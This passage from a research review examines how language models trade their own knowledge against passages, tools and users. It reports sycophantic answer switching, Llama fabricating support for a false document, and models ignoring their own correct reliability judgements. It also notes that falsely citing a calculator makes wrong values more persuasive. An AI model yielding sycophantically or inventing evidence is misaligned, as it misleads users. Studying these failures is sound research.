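*The SMeL Test* most clearly shows the gap between judging a source and using it. Some of its documents imitate web pages from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Others are rambling texts of unknown origin. Each document carries a web address or a note that the source is unknown. The subjects are invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so a model has no prior answer and must rely on source quality. The prompts tell the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

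There are three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is untrustworthy, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures. A Britannica article might put an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story mentions $9.5 billion. In the third, the model writes a factual summary based on two documents, one of them unreliable, and makes an error if it includes material from the unreliable one. The table gives each model's lowest and highest error rates across sources.

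| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a single untrustworthy source | 99–100% | 37–71% | 96–100% | 99–100% |
| Choose between contradictory sources | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–7% | 1–28% |
| Keep unreliable material out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 24–79% | 41–87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reason before they answer, unlike GPT-4o. The paper concludes that reasoning helps in all three tasks, but its figures support this well only for contradictory sources, where o4-mini made far fewer errors than GPT-4o. When the only source was untrustworthy, o4-mini and o3 repeated it almost every time, as GPT-4o did. In summaries, o3 included more material from 4chan, fan fiction and unknown sources than GPT-4o did. The larger Gemma and Llama models were mostly no better than the smaller ones.

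The difference between the first two tasks suggests that models use their judgement of a source mainly when the prompt also contains a better source. In the first task, the only figure available came from fan fiction, and the models gave that figure rather than answer "I don't know". A bridge question with one doubtful passage is similar in that the prompt contains no rival answer, although the model has its own answer in its weights.

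Every model in the test correctly identified the better sources when asked directly. Some wrote down the right judgement and then did not act on it. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. Its first draft mentioned grants in general terms, but its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

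Gemini made a similar error with real news articles that the researchers had edited to contradict each other. In one article, Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt, and in another he wore a pink one. Gemini declined to choose, even though it explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source. It abstained in 22% of such cases, which accounts for most of its 24% error rate.

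Models therefore fail most clearly at acting on a judgement of reliability, because in these cases they had already noticed the source and assessed it correctly. GPT-5.4's and Qwen's insensitivity to percentages is weaker evidence, since nobody asked them how they interpreted the percentages. The models in *The SMeL Test* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though the small open models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 had the same gap between judging reliability and acting on it.

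## What decides whether a model keeps its own answer or yields?

Of the influences researchers have compared directly, the wording of the task most affects whether a model keeps its own answer. How well the model knows the fact also matters, though in some prompts models follow a false sentence about a famous film almost as readily as one about an obscure film.

Older studies disagreed about how often models yield. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they switched to the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Both figures come from the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 paper in which Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tries to reconcile such results.

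Jeripity Venkata sorts the experiments into three "regimes". In the first, a document comes before the question and nothing in the prompt brings up the model's own answer. In the second, the context also brings up the model's own answer, usually because the model has already given it in the conversation. In the third, the task specifies which source the model should use. These distinctions explain why a model that accepts a document presented alone may resist the same document after seeing evidence for its own answer.

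It doesn't explain the gap between Longpre and Xie, because both belong to the first situation. Jeripity Venkata attributes that gap to how the two groups made their false passages. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a real passage and left the rest alone. In the bridge example, this would be like changing 1931 to 1958 but keeping a sentence about the Great Depression. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, which had no such conflicting details.

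Jeripity Venkata didn't test this explanation, but Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide some support for it. When they replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the passage's answer became more probable in all 31 open models they tested, with a median rise of 0.19. To check whether length alone caused this, they also put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the one-sentence claim and the question. In an older Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, this filler raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other families the filler had mixed effects and sometimes lowered the share by more than 30 points, so length can't account for the consistent effect of coherent passages.

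### After the model has answered once

For the main experiment in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one version, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in a conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source contradicting that answer.

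The table shows how often each model gave the false answer for the least and most viewed subjects.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
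| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When the models saw only the sentence, only Llama resisted it much more often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. Once the models had given their own answers, how well known the subject was made a clear difference in four of the five. Llama's rate of yielding to the sentence fell from 0.85 for obscure subjects to 0.54 for well-known ones. DeepSeek's low rates overstate how often it kept its own answer, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of these conversations.

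Reminding the model of its earlier answer within a single prompt, with "You said" followed by the answer, had much less effect. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the commercial models treat such a reminder as the user's claim, and that the earlier answer only really competes with the false sentence when it appears in the model's own turn. But the conversation also included the words "New source disagrees", which alerted the model to a conflict, and the single prompt didn't. A model that has already answered may also stick to its answer to be consistent, as people do.

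Fame is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they gave up were already wrong. In the single-prompt version, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Part of the effect of fame may therefore come from whether the model knew the answer or was guessing.

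Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed that models rely more on memory for people and places that appeared often in their training data, and found such a relationship. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested this with the capitals of 218 countries, the pattern held in 17 of their 31 models. It disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. Those models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so they may have learned even the least-mentioned capitals well. Alternatively, the word counts that Fouilhé and colleagues used may not match Qwen3's training data.

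The same experiments give a reason to distrust any single rate of answering from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement unchanged and varied only the form of the question, from "What is the capital of" a country to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points.

### When the task names the source

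Jeripity Venkata then took 100 of the PopQA questions and changed only the instruction around the false sentence, telling the model either to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge, or to use its own knowledge and not the document, which "may contain errors".

All five models followed the false sentence nearly every time under the first instruction. Under the second, the context-following rate dropped to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. No other change in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* had as large an effect. Gemini's result is the most informative because it had followed the false sentence more than 94% of the time for well-known subjects, even after giving its own answer. It could still produce that answer when asked for it, so it had been deferring to the context by default, not because it had lost the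 answer.

However, the second prompt both told the models which source to use and warned that the other might be wrong, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the models' resistance. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, barely reacted when Ravikiran and Vohra varied a source's stated accuracy, which suggests that the instruction had more influence than the warning, at least in that model family.

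### How much of its prior a model keeps

A context-following rate shows that a model switched, but not how much weight it gave its own answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured that weight in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, mainly with arithmetic problems. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, but a calculator reports 137.

They first gave the model the problem alone and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer and to a range of wrong ones. Then they added a report of one wrong value, from either a tool or a user, and recorded the probabilities of that value and of the correct answer again. They did this for several wrong values per problem. Some of these values had been nearly as probable as the correct answer before the report, and others had been very improbable. The before and after figures are related by

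$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(t)} = k\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(t)} + s$$

where $v$ is the reported value, $t$ is the correct answer, $q$ gives the probabilities before the report and $p$ those after it. The push from the report is $s$, and $k$ is the weight that the model keeps on its prior. Suppose that, compared with the correct answer, one wrong value starts four log units ahead of another. If it is still four units ahead after the model has read a report of each, $k$ is 1. If its lead has shrunk to two units, $k$ is 0.5.

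Full weight is 1 because Bayes' rule, in log-odds form, adds new evidence to the prior log-odds without changing them. The strength of a report, even one strong enough to overturn the prior, is counted in $s$. A $k$ below 1 means the model has discarded part of its prior before weighing the report.

Kawada and Kellis estimated $k$ at between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In the bridge example, the model's prior odds are 8 to 1 for year A over year B. Suppose it reads a passage that is four times as likely to exist if year B is right. With full weight on the prior, the model still favors year A by 2 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, the prior odds shrink to 2.3 to 1, and the passage then shifts the odds to 1.7 to 1 in favor of year B.

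The weight was positive overall, so the models still adopted some wrong answers more readily than others, especially their own usual mistakes. In 65% of cases, Gemma-4-31B adopted the wrong answer it most often gave unaided, compared with 6% for other wrong values about as far from the truth. A source that makes the same errors as the model is therefore more likely to mislead it than one that makes different errors equally often.

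### A tool's word and a user's word

Each of the nine models kept less of its prior when the wrong value came from a tool than when it came from a user. The weights on the prior ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools and from 0.30 to 0.85 for users. The table shows five of the models and what would be left of prior odds of 8 to 1.

| Model | Weight, user | Weight, tool | 8 to 1 becomes, user | 8 to 1 becomes, tool |
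|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 5.9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 3.6 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 3.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 2.9 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |

Gemma-4-E4B was the extreme case. Once a tool reported a value, the model's prior estimate of that value's plausibility had no effect on its answer. Besides reducing the weight of the prior, tool reports also pushed answers more strongly toward the reported value.

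The claimed source mattered even within a user's message. All nine models adopted a wrong value more often after "my calculator showed" it than after "I believe the answer is" the same value, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. The name of the tool made little difference. The models could not check that a calculator existed, so anyone who can write into the prompt can make a wrong value more persuasive by claiming a calculator produced it.

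Software can deliver a retrieved passage as the output of a search tool or paste it into the user's message. If the arithmetic results carry over, the same passage would pull the model further from its own answer when it comes from the tool. Kawada and Kellis didn't test retrieved passages, though they found weights of 0.13 to 0.69 in word problems, logic puzzles and physics. Arithmetic also differs from questions of fact because a model can work out the answer again.

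Applying the benchmark of 1 across different wrong values also assumes that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose the model treats a calculator as likely to make the same mistakes the model makes. A report of 137, a natural mistake, would then be weaker evidence for 137 than a report of some bizarre number would be for that number. A perfectly Bayesian reader who expected such shared mistakes would also show a weight below 1. But this is an odd thing to expect of a calculator, and it would explain the table only if the model applied it more to tools than to people.

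### Uncertain models yield more often

*ClashEval* found that models follow a passage less often when they have assigned a high probability to their own answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link when a user suggests another answer. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. To measure uncertainty, they sampled each model's choice 50 or 100 times per question and computed the entropy of those choices.

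Each model then chose one of four options. In the next message, Guo and colleagues offered it a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked for a final decision. They counted how often it switched, whether or not its first choice had been correct. On the economics questions, the models switched in 10% of cases on average when their entropy had been zero and 38% when it had been higher. Llama 3.3's rate rose from 7% to 77%, and GPT-5.4's from 5.5% to 22%. On the medical questions, the average rates were about 11 points higher when entropy had been above zero. Olmo 3.1 was an exception on the business questions, switching no more often when it was uncertain.

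It is sensible for a model to yield more when it is unsure. Switching at zero entropy is more worrying, and it averaged 29% on questions about medical diagnosis. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training that rewards models for pleasing users. The data don't establish that cause. A request to reconsider implies that the first answer was wrong, and a model may act on that implication for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

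The link between uncertainty and yielding is also a correlation. Questions that make a model uncertain tend to be harder and have more plausible wrong options. GPT-5.4 switched more readily when the new option was one it had already been inclined to choose. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the question the same.

### Can the model's reasoning explain a switch?

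One way to find out why a model switched is to read its reasoning. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata collected 71 pairs of replies in which a model followed a false document under one prompt and rejected it under another. The prompts differed in whether the user presented the document as a source or told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

One pair of replies concerned Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. In one reply, Claude accepted that there might be a politician of that name, and in the other it rejected the claim. Both replies mentioned his astronomy, the comet he helped discover in 1965, and his guitar teaching.

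Jeripity Venkata measured how similar such replies were by converting them to lists of numbers, as a retriever does with passages. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, pairs with the same answer 0.817, and random pairs about different questions 0.140. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

Someone who reads only the facts a model recites will therefore learn little about which way it will decide. The study is weaker evidence that the reasoning hides the cause. The prompt differed within each pair, so an honest explanation would mention the document or the instruction to use prior knowledge. But Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and such an explanation would use those phrases. Two replies about the same astronomer will also resemble each other whatever they conclude.

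In the study, when Llama followed a false document, it sometimes made up independent support for it. When asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. After allowing for false alarms, Jeripity Venkata estimates that about 9% of Llama's replies that followed the false document contained invented support of this kind.

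Kawada and Kellis come closer to a causal test. They intervened inside the model to change its answer, and found that its stated verdict on the suggested answer could then change to match, so at least in those cases the verdict followed from the answer.

### Attention heads for memory and for the passage

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one being processed. A researcher can test whether a head affects the answer by setting its output to zero. Comparing replies alone cannot show this.

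In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They scored each of its 1,200 attention heads by how sensitive the answers "Paris" and "Rome" were to it. Some heads in the later layers mattered mostly for "Paris" and others mostly for "Rome". They called the first group memory heads and the second context heads.

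Sensitivity scores can mix up the influence of different heads, so Jin and colleagues next changed one head at a time while holding the others fixed. Finally, they switched off the heads that worked against whichever answer they wanted the model to give. Averaged over eight models, switching off context heads raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These heads therefore help cause the choice, at least for one-sentence claims about capitals in models from 2023 or earlier.

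The division of heads into two kinds didn't hold for longer passages. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports on four heads in a small Gemma model whose removal made the false answer more likely when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph, removing two of the four instead made the false answer less likely, by 0.17 and 0.13. A head's effect evidently depends on what the earlier layers pass to it.

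The gains from removing individual heads also didn't add together when several were removed at once. With a coherent false paragraph, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best single component raised this to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single control instead of a set of heads. They trained Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to follow an explicit instruction either to ignore the text in the prompt or to rely only on it. They then found one direction in the activity of a single layer where the value, in effect one number, indicated which instruction the model had received. Changing that number switched the model between answering from memory and answering from the prompt.

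The same direction also worked with prompts that contained no such instruction, and in versions of the models without this training, including base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Minder and colleagues also found that models were better at the task when the two instructions produced clearly different values along this direction. This suggests that models normally use the direction to make the choice, which the steering results alone would not show. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a related method, SpARE, which pushes models towards either source by adjusting internal features linked to the choice.

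### Words become likelier because they are in the prompt

A passage influences a model's answer partly because words that appear in a prompt become more probable in the reply, whether or not the model evaluates the passage. This effect is called contextual entrainment. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, it happens even with random words, though false statements have a larger effect than random words.

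*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, June 2026) extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. One prompt contains the sentence "Paris is part of France", followed by a question about which country Tokyo is in. Including this true but irrelevant sentence makes it a much more probable reply. The same happens with the false sentence "Tokyo is part of France" when the prompt contains that instead.

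The effect also appeared in the answers that models wrote. Liu and Chu tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the six versions answered 74% of the questions correctly with no added sentence, 56% with an irrelevant true sentence, and 47% with a false sentence about the subject of the question. Instruction tuning reduced the losses but didn't remove them. With the false sentence, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79% to 22% in the base version and from 79% to 55% in the tuned version.

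Larger models generally showed less entrainment, except with false sentences about the subject of the question, where the effect grew slightly with size. Those are the sentences that create knowledge conflicts, so using a larger model may not offer much protection in such conflicts.

To test causation, Liu and Chu searched for heads whose removal would stop a model from preferring the sentence in the prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) explains that if each kind of fact had its own heads, as earlier work had suggested, developers might need a separate search for each kind. Liu and Chu found a set of heads, 2% to 4% of the total, that contributed to this preference across many kinds of fact.

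In the unaltered models, putting a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable on average. Switching off the shared heads reduced that factor to about 3, while switching off the same number of random heads changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the shared heads cause part of the effect. Switching them off lowered accuracy on prompts without an added sentence by only about two points.

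Switching off the heads is only a partial remedy. It raised accuracy from 61% to 65% when Liu and Chu tested it with irrelevant true sentences, but they didn't report whether it also stops a model from accepting a false sentence about Tokyo. A model also needs some way to copy from a passage, because otherwise it couldn't use the answer in a correct one.

### An instruction to obey, or a prior that counts for too little?

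Models may defer too much to a passage because they treat it as part of the task and answer as if the user had asked what the document says. Alternatively, they may weigh the passage against their own answer but give their own answer too little weight.

If a model takes the passage as an instruction, it should follow it about equally often for famous and obscure facts, and it should stop when told to. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved much like this. Given only the false sentence, they followed it at least 96% of the time however well known the subject was, and an explicit instruction lowered the rate to 12% or less. Zhu and colleagues' finding on labels also fits, since "Instruction:" made GPT-5.5 choose a wrong option far more often than "Example:" did.

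The flat rates are weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction, because a passage with enough influence would bring the rate close to 100% for every fact, leaving no room for a difference. The instruction's effect is stronger evidence because a model that had lost its own answer couldn't have produced it again on request. Kawada and Kellis found something similar inside the models they traced. A suggested answer outscored the correct one mainly because its own score rose, by about nine times as much as the correct answer's score fell.

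Treating the passage as an instruction can't fully explain why the open models yield. Llama and DeepSeek still followed the false sentence in at least half of cases after Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge. The hints that Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested still shifted answers after an explicit warning not to trust the source. Entrainment also affects base models, and it occurs even with random words, which can't be read as a request.

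A model that reads a certainty note perfectly could still defer too much if it underweights its prior. With a weight of 0.4, the bridge prior flattens from 0.80 for year A and 0.10 for year B to 0.53 and 0.23. Mixing this flattened prior with the context-based answer at 30% certainty gives year B 0.46 and year A 0.37, so the wrong year is more probable. In practice, this would look like the failure to recall the prior answer that Shayegh and colleagues found.

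The two explanations may also describe one process. The weight on the prior fell when a report came from a tool, and the usual reason to call a tool is to use its output. A model's reading of the task could therefore determine the weight. The instruction explanation would then be more basic, and entrainment would be an additional effect that doesn't depend on the task.

A test could separate them by stating that the question is about the real bridge and that the passage is only evidence, while keeping the 30% note. If a model gives year B in 95 of 100 replies because it misunderstood the task, the count should fall to about 37, the interpolation target. If it also gives its prior a weight of only 0.4, the count should fall only to about 46.

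## What makes models weigh a doubtful passage better?

Software can query a model without the passage to get the model's own answer, and then restore some of the weight that the model takes away from that answer. In tests from 2025 and 2026, methods that use this or related ideas raised accuracy on false passages by 5 to 65 percentage points, though most also lowered accuracy on correct passages by a few points. Few of these methods can use a stated certainty for a particular passage, such as "30% certain", and their developers measured accuracy, not obedience error. The prompting strategy of Shayegh and colleagues, which cut obedience error by 25%, is still the only remedy here tested on that measure.

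### Mixing two outputs while the model writes

Contrastive decoding changes how the software picks each token. It runs the model twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without, and combines the two sets of probabilities before choosing. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that several existing versions use the same formula with different exponents:

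$$q(y) \propto \text{prior}(y)^{1-\tau}\,\text{context}(y)^{\tau}$$

Here $y$ is a candidate token and $\tau$ sets how much the passage counts. At 0 the model answers from memory, and at 1 it answers as it normally would with the passage in the prompt. Values between 0 and 1 give a geometric mixture of the two. Above 1 the formula extrapolates, and the exponent on the prior becomes negative, so tokens the model favored from memory lose probability.

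Extrapolation makes sense for a model that relies too heavily on outdated knowledge. Suppose a model gives year A a probability of 0.80 and year B 0.10 from memory, then 0.50 and 0.40 after reading a correct passage. The probabilities have shifted a lot, but the model would still answer year A. With $\tau$ set to 2, year B wins by about 5 to 1. Context-aware decoding (CAD), the best-known version, used $\tau = 2$ in Jiang and colleagues' tests. A later version, AdaCAD, sets $\tau$ to 1 plus a measure of how much the two outputs disagree. COIECD and CoCoA also used values of 1 or higher. All four methods were designed for correct passages, so when the passage is wrong they push the model further into the error.

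To test both situations, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts. They asked each model about each fact in three wordings without a passage, and kept the fact only if the model got all three right or all three wrong. They then paired known facts with false passages, unknown facts with correct passages, and known facts with correct passages, with 400 questions of each kind.

The paper's own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), chooses a new exponent $\tau$ for every token. It sets $\tau$ above 1 if the highest probability in the model's output is greater with the passage than without it, and below 1 otherwise. How far $\tau$ moves from 1 depends on how much the two outputs disagree, but $\tau$ stays between 0 and 2. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

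| Model | False passage, normal | False, CAD | False, ARR | Correct passage, normal | Correct, CAD | Correct, ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 |

The columns for correct passages cover facts the models didn't know. CAD scored poorly even with these passages, partly because extrapolation also disrupts when the model stops. Llama-3 continued past the answer and copied whole sentences, while Qwen stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact matching marks both kinds of answer wrong, so CAD's low scores exaggerate how often it chose the wrong fact.

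ARR recovered many answers that the models had lost, but with a false passage it still failed at least two-thirds of the time. One likely reason is that it uses raw probabilities, which *ClashEval* found to favor the passage. With correct passages, ARR lowered the scores of three models in the table by two to four points. The drop was larger on Natural Questions, an ordinary question set, where Qwen's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

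No fixed exponent would have done well on both helpful and misleading passages. As Jiang and colleagues raised the exponent $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75 for Llama-3, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 71% on facts it needed the passage for, but fell from 92% to 18% on facts it knew and the passage got wrong. When they kept ARR's choice of direction but fixed the strength at 0.5, Qwen's overall TriState score dropped only from 63.3% to 59.9%, so most of the gain came from choosing correctly between the passage and the model's own answer.

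The method needs the model's token probabilities at every step, so it can't be used with commercial services that return only text. It also doesn't take the source's reliability as an input. A developer could set $\tau$ to a passage's stated certainty, but at 30% the geometric mixture would rank year B first for the bridge, whereas the target favors year A.

### Intervening only when the outputs disagree

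*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) introduces Intent-Guided Decoding, which changes the model's normal output only when the model's memory conflicts with the passage. The method is designed to follow the passage when the user asks what a document says, and to rely on it less when the user asks what is true.

The software runs the model on the original prompt, on a prompt with an instruction to follow a relevant snippet of the passage, and on three differently worded prompts without the passage (the memory prompts). It averages the results from the memory prompts to get a steadier estimate of what the model believes without the passage. Before the model writes anything, a filter returns the memory answer at once if three conditions hold: the three memory answers largely agree with each other and differ from the passage's answer, the model favors the memory answer over the passage's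 by at least 3 to 1 (adjusted for length) on the memory prompts, and it doesn't favor the passage's answer on the original prompt.

In all other cases the software corrects the output token by token:

$$p_{\text{final}}(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(y)}{p_{\text{memory}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ moves the answer towards the passage, a negative one moves it towards memory, and zero changes nothing. $\lambda$ stays at zero while the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of disagreement, is below 0.10 between the two sources. Above that, $\lambda$ grows gradually and reaches full strength at 0.35.

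Whether the correction favors the passage or the model's memory depends on a preset level of trust in the passage, which is 0.9 if the user wants the document followed and 0.3 if the user wants the truth. The software adjusts this level by how concentrated each source's probabilities are. At 0.3, the starting odds are 7 to 3 against the passage, so its output must score more than 2.3 times as high for concentration as the output from memory before the correction favors it. The software weakens the correction if the snippet doesn't support the passage's answer well or if the answers from memory differ.

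Jin and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions with correct passages and three with false ones. The table gives average accuracy when the prompt asked for the truth and warned that the passage might be misleading. The prompts for the "normal" columns included the same warning.

| Model | Correct passage, normal | Correct passage, corrected | False passage, normal | False passage, corrected |
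|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2% | 81.4% | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7% | 79.7% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9% | 69.1% | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 81.3% | 77.3% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

With the warning alone, the models were wrong on most false passages, which left a lot of room for improvement. The correction gained 23 to 48 points on false passages and lost two to five on correct ones. It also helped when the prompt told Qwen2.5-14B to follow the document, raising the share of replies that did so on the NQ-Swap set from 63% to 81%.

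The test favors the method, however, because the models' memory was often weak when the passage was correct and strong when it was false. The models could answer only 24% to 39% of the questions from memory on two of the three sets with correct passages, compared with 39% to 93% on the sets with false passages. This makes the confidence of the memory answer an unusually good guide to whether the passage is right. It would be a worse guide for a company whose files contain errors about obscure products, because the model would know little about them.

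When the prior came from one memory prompt instead of an average over three, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on false passages fell from about 74% to 55%. A correction based on one wording of the question reflects the peculiarities of that wording. The extra prompts also add a lot of computation, since each token can require five sets of probabilities.

The trust level of 0.3 resembles the note in the third bridge prompt, but it applies to every passage in truth-seeking mode, whether from an encyclopaedia or a forum. The developers chose it by hand. Lower values recovered more answers when the passage was false but lost more when it was correct.

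### Telling the system how often passages are right

Pham and Tran's system takes the share of correct passages in a collection as an explicit setting, $\pi$. It also collects what the model knows in a separate step, since a model that has just read a false claim rarely contradicts it. A Qwen model correctly answered only 8.2% of questions it could answer from memory after it had read a false version of the facts, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Having the model first write down what it knew raised this to 67.0%. The same step raised Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0% to 32.2%.

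The model writes this knowledge as short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the retrieved facts. The software asks for notes six times and counts how often each one appears, on the theory that a model's guesses vary more than its knowledge does. A small trained network then estimates the probability that each note is true. The software puts that estimate into words, such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly", and gives the notes to the model along with the unchanged passage. The model's reply presents the passage's claims separately from the model's own knowledge.

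A second trained component, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability of being correct. A quarter of the passages in its training data were correct, so when the share of correct passages, $\pi$, is different, it applies Pham and Tran's log-odds correction to the probabilities of answers that come from the passage. Suppose the selector gives the passage's answer 0.50 and the memory answer 0.60. The correction lowers the passage's answer to 0.25 if $\pi$ is 0.10 and raises it to 0.75 if $\pi$ is 0.50. The two answers are equally probable when $\pi$ is one third, and the system follows the passage when $\pi$ is higher. If no candidate gets more than 0.50, the system declines to answer.

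In this example, the memory answer's probability stays at 0.60 whatever the setting. That isn't quite right, because two conflicting answers can't both be correct, so if one becomes more likely, the other should become less likely. Pham and Tran accept this error because it favors keeping the model's knowledge.

The table shows the system's lead over the best rival, in points of right answers minus wrong ones, when the system was given the true share of correct passages.

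| Share of correct passages | Lead over best rival, Qwen | Lead over best rival, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 (not significant) |
| 99% | 1.5 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

The comparison favors the rival methods, because Pham and Tran picked the best one after seeing the scores. With Qwen, the best rival at 10% ignored the passages, and the best at 75% and above sampled several answers and kept the most consistent one. An operator would need to know what kind of collection they had to choose the right fixed method, and would have to switch methods if the collection changed.

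Setting $\pi$ too low moderately lowers the score when the passages are right. On correct facts, the Qwen system scored 64.3 at 0.25 and 73.3 at high settings, compared with 70.5 for a single prompt with no added machinery. Setting $\pi$ too high does far more damage. On false facts, the score fell from 17.9 at 0.25 to −63.7 at 0.99.

The system helps only if the model has useful knowledge of its own. On questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen version scored 2.0, while the single prompt scored 11.4. Raising $\pi$ to 0.99 increased the Qwen version's score to 8.8. The selector also needs training data that resembles the questions it will be used on, and each model needs its own version of the network that judges notes. The system takes five to six seconds to answer each question. Most of the pipeline uses only the model's text, but one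 step uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a note is correct.

Pham and Tran tried two simpler designs before this one, and both failed. In the first, the model checked each retrieved fact, and the facts it rejected were deleted. This did no better than deleting facts at random, because the model lost information it needed. In the second, they kept all the facts and labelled each with how strongly the model believed it. This lowered the score by one to four points, because a low rating could mean either that the fact was false or that the model had never heard of it. A certainty note that a model generates about its own reading may have the same ambiguity, unlike a note from someone who has checked the source.

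### Arguing about the passage before answering

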